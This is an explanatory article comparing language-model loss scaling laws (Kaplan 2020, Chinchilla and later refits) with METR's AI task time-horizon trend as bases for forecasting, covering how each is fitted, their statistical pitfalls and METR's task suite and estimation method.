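# AI task time horizons and loss scaling laws compared as bases for forecasting

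## What a trend needs before it can carry a forecast

Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress extend a curve fitted to past results. The two most widely used curves are loss scaling laws and the time horizon trend. A loss scaling law relates a language model's prediction error to the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the amount of computation used to train it. The horizon trend plots the length of task that the best AI systems complete about half the time against their release dates. Companies that build models use loss laws to plan training runs, while people forecasting when AI will be able to do a particular piece of work mostly use the horizon trend. Both curves fit past data closely, but a close fit is weaker evidence about next year's results than it seems.

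### The two curves

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a long stretch of text it has not seen, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one tenth the loss would be 2.30, and guessing uniformly among a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Some writers report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so loss is also called "log-perplexity". Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of training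 text, so a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave the loss law its best-known early form in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute increased, provided that neither of the other two was the bottleneck. The network's depth and width hardly mattered when the parameter count was held fixed. The law therefore relates loss to quantities a developer can choose to increase, and does not include time. A developer can use it to predict the loss of a model ten times larger, and the prediction is the same whether the training happens next month or in ten years.

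METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, drew the other curve. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected timings of skilled people on software tasks of very different lengths. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs much faster takes 8 hours. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long they take people, not the system. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can do every two-hour task, and at an 80% success rate the horizons were four to six times shorter. Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110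 minutes for its o3. The fitted horizon's doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, though METR's later estimates for models released since 2023 are shorter. The curve plots horizon against calendar date, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from money, data or better ideas.

### Power laws and exponentials

The two curves also differ in mathematical form. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another given factor. For models with plenty of data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

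L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words). Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Ten times the parameters multiplies it by 0.84, as this table, computed from the formula, shows.

| Parameters, N | Loss, L (nats) | log₁₀ N | log₁₀ L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 6 | 0.604 |
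| 10 million | 3.37 | 7 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 8 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9 | 0.376 |

The gains in the second column shrink, from 0.65 to 0.54 to 0.45, even though each row has ten times as many parameters as the one above. In the last column every step is the same size, 0.076, which is the exponent. This is why a power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with the exponent as its slope. With a slope this shallow, halving the loss through parameters alone would take about nine thousand times as many of them. Halving it through compute, where the fitted exponent is 0.050, would take about a million times as much compute.

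The loss in a formula like this one approaches zero, but Kaplan and colleagues said that the real curve must flatten out before then because text is not perfectly predictable. The part of the loss that no amount of scale removes is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the excess loss. Once a formula includes a constant for the irreducible loss, the excess loss falls on the straight line. Nobody knows the constant for certain. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki lists the "unknown floor" among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

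An exponential multiplies by a fixed factor in each equal stretch of time. With h₀ for the horizon at the start and T for the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

The next table assumes a doubling time of 207 days and starts from 60 minutes, the horizon METR (2026) estimated for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later rows are calculated from these two numbers and are not estimates for actual models.

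| Days elapsed, t | Horizon, h (minutes) | log₁₀ h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1.778 |
| 207 | 120 | 2.079 |
| 414 | 240 | 2.380 |
| 621 | 480 | 2.681 |

Here only the vertical axis needs a logarithm, and the horizontal axis stays in days. The last column rises by 0.301 (the logarithm of 2) per row. METR's chart has this kind of axis, so a straight line on it means exponential growth, as *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year. At 89 days, the figure METR got in January 2026 when it counted only models released since 2024, the factor is about 17.

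Both trends look like straight lines when charted, but their horizontal axes differ. The horizon chart's axis is calendar time, while the loss chart's axis is an input such as compute, and each step to the right means paying for ten times as much of it. To get a date from a loss law, a forecaster therefore has to add a schedule for the inputs. If compute doubles every so many months, the power law in compute becomes an exponential decline in loss over time. A change in the pace of spending would then bend the trend over time even if the power law still held.

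The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss may have broken in 2026. OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed body of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted it against release date in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute. More compute moves a developer along an existing loss law, while better methods replace that law with one that has different constants. A break in the trend over time therefore doesn't show whether any law relating loss to inputs has broken. It would still be a serious problem for anyone who had extended the 2022–2025 line as if it were a law.

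### Three tests

What would justify extending either line? Three questions help, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

A trend can support a forecast only if its metric measures what forecasters think it measures, a property statisticians call construct validity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares METR's chart with Moore's law, about the number of components on a chip, and with the Keeling curve of carbon dioxide in the air. Those two charts plot physical quantities, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks are in the suite, how long people took to do them, and the curve used to turn success rates into a single number. Loss is much closer to a direct measurement, since anyone with the model and the text can compute it, although two losses are comparable only on the same text split into the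 same tokens. But Pachocki concedes that loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. A forecaster could therefore predict loss accurately and still be wrong about what the model will be able to do.

Before a trend can support a forecast, the fitted curve needs to pass an out-of-sample test, which checks it against results that nobody used to fit it. Several different curves will usually pass close to the same dozen points and then diverge beyond them, and Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating any model's horizon, so the method does not build in the exponential, which appeared when METR plotted the estimates. That does not settle whether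 the trend will continue, and a forecast also depends on how far it extends beyond the data. The 2020 parameter law was based on models spanning about six orders of magnitude, so extending it by another factor of ten was a modest step. The time-horizon record runs from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, which is just under twelve doublings. Reaching a month of human work (167 hours) would take another six and a half, more than half the length of the existing record.

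A trend can better support a forecast when a theory explains the curve and has passed tests on other evidence. The tests matter more than the explanation, because it is easy to invent a mechanism that yields a straight line one has already seen, and such a mechanism adds little to what the line already shows. A tested theory is useful because it specifies the conditions under which the curve holds, so a forecaster can watch those conditions instead of waiting for the curve to bend.

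It is tempting to run the last two questions together and to treat a curve without a theory as numerology. The history of physics has a clean counterexample. Hydrogen gives off visible light at four wavelengths, 410, 434, 486 and 656 nanometres. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that one formula produces all four:

wavelength = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

With n = 3 the formula gives 656.1 nanometres, and with n = 4 it gives 486.0. Balmer had no physical reason for the squares or for the 364.5, but n = 7 gives 397 nanometres, where there is also a hydrogen line. Johannes Rydberg generalised the formula in 1888, and the general version implies another series in the ultraviolet, starting near 121.5 nanometres. Theodore Lyman began finding that series in 1906. Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913 with a model of the atom in which the electron can occupy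 only certain orbits. His model yielded Balmer's constant from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, all of which physicists had measured in quite different experiments. It also showed that the formula applies only to atoms with a single electron.

From 1885 to 1913, Balmer's formula for hydrogen's spectral lines kept passing out-of-sample tests without a theory to explain it, and refusing to use it for lack of a theory would have been a mistake. That should count in favour of any AI curve that keeps predicting well. How much it should count is less clear, because hydrogen did not change over those 28 years, whereas AI developers change their methods and budgets from year to year, and the horizon trend reflects the combined effect of those changes. A loss law is less exposed to this problem because it includes the inputs as variables, but it too comes from one way of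 training on one kind of text. A good record is therefore weaker evidence for these AI trends than it was for Balmer's formula, and a tested theory would be more useful.

### Who relies on which curve

Developers rely on loss because it lets them learn from small training runs before they pay for a large one. With the 2020 equations, they could work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Jared Kaplan, the first author of that work and now chief science officer at Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict raw text. Loss has recently gained a political use as well. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss,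 that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

The horizon trend has a much larger audience. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres. Nguyen and Fithian credit the same chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development. People use the chart to predict when AI will reach a given capability because it has dates on it. METR did so too when it published the trend, extrapolating to month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI systems at work inside OpenAI and Google manage far shorter tasks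 than extrapolations of the chart imply. This objection is about validity, and it could be correct even if the trend on METR's own tasks stays exponential.

Some forecasting mistakes also take longer to discover than others. A developer whose loss scaling law is inaccurate will find out when the training run ends. An investor or government that relies on a forecast of task time horizons several years ahead may not find out until it has spent most of the money or passed the legislation.

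## Fitting a loss law

To settle a large model's size and the amount of training text in advance, a developer trains many small models, fits a formula to their losses and extrapolates. The usual formula is one that a DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), proposed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants to be fitted. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Because the formula adds the two terms, it assumes that extra training tokens lower the loss by the same number of nats in a small model as in a large one.

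Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much text, the formula gives:

- parameter term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163
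- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

About 87% of this loss is irreducible, and two thirds of the rest comes from the limited amount of training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. Its parameter term is smaller, at 0.05, but its data term is 0.25. This brings its predicted loss to 1.99, so by this formula Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

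### Collecting the runs

The first choice is which small models to train. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The range matters because the real curve may bend. When they fitted separate straight lines to the lower, middle and upper thirds of their best runs, the slopes differed, so very small models would have given a different forecast from larger ones.

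The runs also need to vary in their ratio of tokens to parameters. If every run used 20 tokens per parameter, D would always be 20N, and the formula would contain two power laws in N, which are hard to separate in a fit if a and b are similar. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares designs that fix the ratio with designs that vary it. On Wikipedia text, the fitted value of A was 4.26 million with one design and 239 with the other.

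All the runs should follow one training recipe that works well at every size. L(N, D) is meant to be the lowest loss achievable with N parameters and D tokens, so a badly trained model contributes a point that is too high. For experiments that also vary the training settings, *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the lowest-loss run for each pair of N and D before fitting. Building a two-variable law takes more resources than building a law in compute alone, because it needs near-best runs across the whole grid and not just along its lower edge.

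The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, is the setting that has caused the most argument. Developers usually raise it from zero over a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model ended up noticeably worse if the schedule for lowering it was more than 25% longer than the run. The loss measured halfway through a long run will therefore be higher than the final loss of a run planned for half that length.

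Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss, smoothed over neighbouring steps, rather than the loss on held-out text. This was legitimate because their runs ended before going through the whole dataset, so each passage was new to the model when it predicted it.

The fitted exponent depends on whether N includes the model's embeddings, the parameters that encode each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because models of different depths then fell on a single curve, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Including them changes the count only slightly for a large model but greatly for a small one. In the 2020 architecture, a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.47 billion parameters without its vocabulary embeddings and 1.56 billion with them. A model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has 0.39 million without them and 6.8 million with them. The larger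 model is therefore about 3,750 times the size of the smaller one without embeddings, but only 230 times with them. The difference in their losses is the same either way, so including embeddings produces a steeper exponent.

### Finding the constants

A fitting program searches for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. With ordinary least squares, a few failed runs could distort the whole curve because every error is squared. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used the Huber loss on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The Huber loss grows with the square of the error up to a threshold of 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss, and only in proportion to the error above that. With a higher threshold, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs badly.

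Because the formula is not linear in its constants, a search that starts from poor values may also settle on a mediocre fit. The team ran the search from 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result. This did not help with a different fault in the same search, which nobody reported until two years later.

### Spending a compute budget

Because compute C is about 6ND, choosing N for a fixed budget also determines D = C/(6N). A bigger model has a smaller parameter term but sees less text, which raises the data term. The loss is lowest where a small change in N would alter the two terms by equal and opposite amounts:

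a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Solving this together with the budget gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)), with G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

The power of C in the first equation is the allocation exponent, which determines how fast model size should grow with the compute budget. Most of the dispute between 2020 and 2024 was about its value. If a and b are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and parameters and tokens grow at the same rate.

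Putting the two solutions back into the formula makes both terms proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). The excess loss therefore follows a power law in compute with exponent

ab/(a+b) = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the excess loss by 10^−0.154, or 0.70. The table starts with Chinchilla and scales it up at the rates the formula gives.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
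|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 198 billion | 4.9 trillion | 0.059 | 0.115 | 1.86 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 560 billion | 17.5 trillion | 0.041 | 0.080 | 1.81 |

Increasing compute tenfold removes 30% of the excess loss but only about 4% of the total loss. Halving the excess loss would take about 91 times the compute.

Chinchilla does not satisfy the condition for the lowest loss. The two sides of the condition come to 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 and 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046, so by the formula the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. The printed constants put the best model for its budget near 32 billion parameters, less than half Chinchilla's actual size, but the predicted loss there is only 0.007 lower. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random starting point of a run moves its loss by about 0.02.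 They also found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The loss curve is so flat near its minimum that a developer can miss the best size by a factor of two with little increase in loss. For the same reason, small errors in the fit can move the estimated optimum a long way.

### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss laws for parameters, compute and data, with an exponent of 0.095 for data. They had good reason for confidence in these laws, as some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. From the laws they derived that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers accordingly built bigger models. OpenAI's GPT-3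 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on 300 billion tokens or fewer.

If data grows as slowly as C^0.27, the 2020 equations eventually contradict each other, because the law for data implies a higher loss than the law for compute does. Kaplan and colleagues noted this and estimated that the two laws would cross near 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. In hindsight, a more mundane explanation is that the exponent of 0.27 was too low. If data had grown as C^0.5, their data law would have let the loss fall as C^−0.048, almost exactly the C^−0.050 of the compute law they had measured.

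Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation in three ways:

- They picked the lowest loss reached at each level of compute from the training curves of models of many sizes, which gave an allocation exponent of 0.50.
- They trained models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, fitted a parabola to each set of losses and took its lowest point, which gave 0.49.
- They fitted the full formula, which gave 0.46.

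All three results contradicted the 2020 law's exponent of 0.73. The team trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one of the size the 2020 law recommended and one of the smaller size the team's first method recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The team then ran a test at nearly 600 times that budget by training Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most benchmarks. On a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

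Two teams had trained the same kind of network and given opposite advice. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, because the 2020 team had used the same long schedule for every run. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, that the 2020 allocation came from the early stages of unfinished training. But Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested the schedule explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, first reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting one thing at a time. These are their results on one of two collections of web text.

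| Setup (each row keeps the earlier changes, except that the last drops the decay) | Allocation exponent | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate to model size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

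The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected that figure for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88. Matching the learning rate decay to each run, which the 2022 team had thought essential, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The exponent in the last row is 0.50, even though the learning rate was constant.

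The faults that mattered all affected small models most. The 2020 team did not count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each token. This layer accounts for about 90% of the compute in the smallest models and 10% in the largest. The warmup also lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. At low compute budgets, that was as much text as the best run should have used in total, so small models needed extra tokens to get through it. This made the best amount of data look too high at low budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

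Errors of this kind are dangerous because they can change the slope of the line without adding scatter, so the fit still looks good. Porian and colleagues' reproduction of the 2020 exponent had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) showed the same effect by deliberately introducing errors into the parameter counts in the 2022 data. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed A but barely affected the exponent a. Adding a constant to every count, which is roughly what including embeddings does, changed the exponent. Constants between minus and plus 40 million moved a from 0.20 to 0.48. Forty million parameters is a negligible share of a 16-billion-parameter model but almost the entire size of the smallest model in the set.

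The compute exponents of the two papers, 0.050 and 0.154, describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss with no constant for its irreducible part, while the 2022 exponent applies only to the excess above that part. If the 2022 formula is exactly right, then for models with a total loss of 2.54, of which 0.85 is excess, one per cent more compute lowers the excess by 0.154% but the total by only 0.051%. Someone fitting a power law without a constant to such models would report an exponent of about 0.05. This is only an illustration, because the two teams used different text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also found that leaving out the constant can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. Porian and colleagues, who included a constant, got an exponent of about 0.1.

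### An optimiser that stopped early

The 2022 paper had an oddity of its own. Its third method recommended a 40-billion-parameter model for Gopher's budget, while the other two recommended something close to 70 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to check the fit but did not have the data, so they recovered it from a chart. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five with very little text for their size and abnormally high losses, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

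L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the difference from the published constants to two causes. The first was rounding. They found the unrounded data exponent, 0.2849, in a comment in the paper's source file, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The second was that the 2022 team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that further improvements fell below the fitting program's stopping threshold, and it stopped before finding the best fit. The 2022 team confirmed this.

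The table applies three sets of constants to Chinchilla, and then to a model with ten times its compute.

| Constants | E | a | b | Loss, Chinchilla | Excess loss | Compute exponent | Loss, tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 0.154 | 1.86 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.92 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 1.85 |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.97 | 0.16 | 0.178 | 1.92 |

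The predicted losses for Chinchilla itself are within 3% of one another, but its excess loss is about a third smaller in the refit because more of the total now counts as irreducible. At tenfold compute, the refit and the unrounded 2022 constants differ by 0.07 nats, which is as much as the predicted gain from the tenfold increase. This matters more for forecasting loss than the disputed allocation does, since missing the best model size does a developer little harm, while the uncertainty in the irreducible loss is unavoidable.

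The refit resolved the oddity. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter (the exact figure depends on the budget and the rounding), whereas theirs imply about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla. With the new constants, the two sides of the condition for the lowest loss come to 0.0283 and 0.0275 for Chinchilla, so the model was very nearly the right size. The original search had failed to find constants that give this result, although the formula allowed them.

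The same fault made the result look far more certain than it was. Statisticians use bootstrapping to measure how much a fit depends on the particular runs in it. They draw many random samples from the data, refit each one and look at the spread of the answers. In the 2022 paper, the program stopped almost where it started on each sample, so the answers hardly varied and the 80% interval for the allocation exponent was only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about fifty times wider, and calculated that one as narrow as the paper's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

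A later check produced a consistent result. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reads 115 points from the published figure by a different method and finds an allocation exponent of about 0.50, with an interval 0.045 wide. It also reproduces the narrow interval by starting every resample from the finished fit instead of searching afresh. According to the paper, this shortcut is common, so other published laws may have intervals that are too narrow for a similar reason.

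### What later refits changed

The advice to increase parameters and text together has held up in several checks. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the model sizes listed in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by its descriptions of the networks. When they refitted the formula with each of three possible sets of sizes, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had already found allocation exponents of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code.

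The constants carry over less well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula to the C4 runs with a and b forced to be equal, and gets 0.353 for both and an irreducible loss of 1.87. The best allocation can also change with the type of model, as it does for diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage over several rounds instead of adding one token at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to them and finds similar exponents, but the best allocation of a given budget uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as under Chinchilla's rule, and a correspondingly smaller model.

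Researchers have also shown that the fitting methods are less reliable than they appear. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports recent findings that the parabola method can be biased when the model sizes cover a wide range or are not centred on the best one, because the true curve is not a parabola. The paper itself studies the set of laws that fit the same runs almost equally well. Reporting only the best fit hides part of this uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the full 2022 dataset well, but that when its constants are fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

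Barkeshli and colleagues go further and recommend abandoning the two-variable formula. They got markedly lower errors by training a small neural network to predict loss from N and D, and they see little theoretical support for simply adding the two terms. Their advice may be good for choosing a model size within the range of existing runs, but it is less useful for forecasting. A formula at least specifies how the curve continues outside that range, while a flexible network gives no particular reason to trust its predictions there.

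They do not object to the power law itself. Loss still follows a power law plus a constant as model size varies with the amount of text fixed, and as the amount of text varies with model size fixed. When they tried exponential curves instead, the squared errors were 50 to 100 times larger for text and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times larger for model size.

In six years of refitting, the allocation exponent went from 0.73 to about 0.50, and estimates of the compute exponent have ranged from 0.05 to 0.18, partly because they measure different things. The refits have not changed the finding that loss falls smoothly, with diminishing returns, as model size or training data grows. Predictions of a large run's loss made before training rely on that smoothness and on constants that the developer has fitted to its own training recipe and text. Using constants from a published paper instead is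 much riskier.

Predictions of loss from compute alone can also be wrong because developers often train a smaller model on far more text to make it cheaper to run. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would take the same training compute as Chinchilla and about a tenth of the compute for each token it later produces. With the 2024 constants, its loss would be 2.03 instead of 1.97. A forecaster who knew only the compute and assumed the best allocation would make about the same error as one who overestimated the budget nearly sixfold.

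## Measuring a time horizon and fitting its doubling time

The horizon trend takes two fits, while a loss law takes only one because a training run yields its loss directly. METR first fits a curve to each AI system's successes and failures to get that system's time horizon, then fits a line to the horizons of successive systems to get the doubling time. This section describes the method that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025. METR has since added longer tasks, most recently for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

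People proposed rating AI by task length before anyone measured it. Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra related the compute used in training to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks an AI would need to do to transform the world. Richard Ngo suggested asking over what length of time AI systems outperform most human experts at most tasks. Kwa and colleagues, who credit all three, turned the idea into a number they could estimate from test results.

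### The tasks

The 2025 task suite, TH1, contains 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | How METR set the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Timed its own employees |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Timed contractors, with staff estimates for 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours each | Fixed the time in advance |

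HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One task, which takes people 56 minutes, is to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. The RE-Bench tasks are small research problems in machine learning. In one, a language model's embeddings are in the wrong order, and the task is to recover as much of the model's performance as possible. Another is a small version of the problem that Chinchilla's designers faced. The task is to find the best combination of model width and training steps for a budget of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and predict the resulting loss, using only trial runs of less than 10¹⁶ FLOP each.

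SWAA consists of single-step tasks, such as deciding which of four files, one of them named credentials.txt, is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them so that it could measure older models. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, recalled on episode 47 of the AXRP podcast that the first version of the chart, from December 2024, used only that year's models and showed a doubling time of four months. METR wanted to find out whether the trend went further back, but older models fail almost everything in HCAST. GPT-3 completed 65% of the SWAA tasks and none of the HCAST tasks. The people who wrote the SWAA tasks had not seen how any model performed on them, so they could not have picked tasks to make the old models fit the trend.

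Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, so the suite has few tasks of lengths in between. GPT-3.5 completed 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks. Lee gives its horizon as about 30 seconds, which is in this gap, so the estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on results for tasks of about that length.

### Timing people and running the AI systems

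METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, had their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. They succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and an ordinary mean would give too much weight to the slowest person. They left out failed attempts, partly because many people failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI, such as boredom.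 They concede that leaving out failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

RE-Bench instead fixes the time and measures the score. Its contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the human time at eight hours and used the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours as the standard for success.

METR then ran each AI system about eight times on each task. A language model only produces text, so METR connected it to a scaffold, a program that lets the model repeatedly issue commands, run code and see the results until it submits an answer. Most of the models used the same scaffold. GPT-2 can't take in enough text at a time to use one, so METR gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, which seems fair because the much stronger GPT-3 scored zero too. METR capped the number of tokens per run, but set the cap high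 enough that success rates leveled off before it, so a higher cap would probably not have lengthened the horizons much.

METR converted each run's score into a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. On a task with a graded score, such as lowering a model's loss, a run passed if it reached the level METR had set to represent human performance. Partial progress earned no credit, which mostly affected the long tasks. When METR tried using the graded scores, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to almost two. Kwa and colleagues think the higher figure overstates the model's ability, because getting an average score of 50% is easier than matching human performance half the time.

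Some tasks are variations on one another. HCAST, for instance, includes several crossword tasks that differ in grid size, and a model that can do one can often do the rest. METR therefore groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

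For each AI system, METR fits this formula to the weighted results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, and t is the task's human time. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits the model by finding the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

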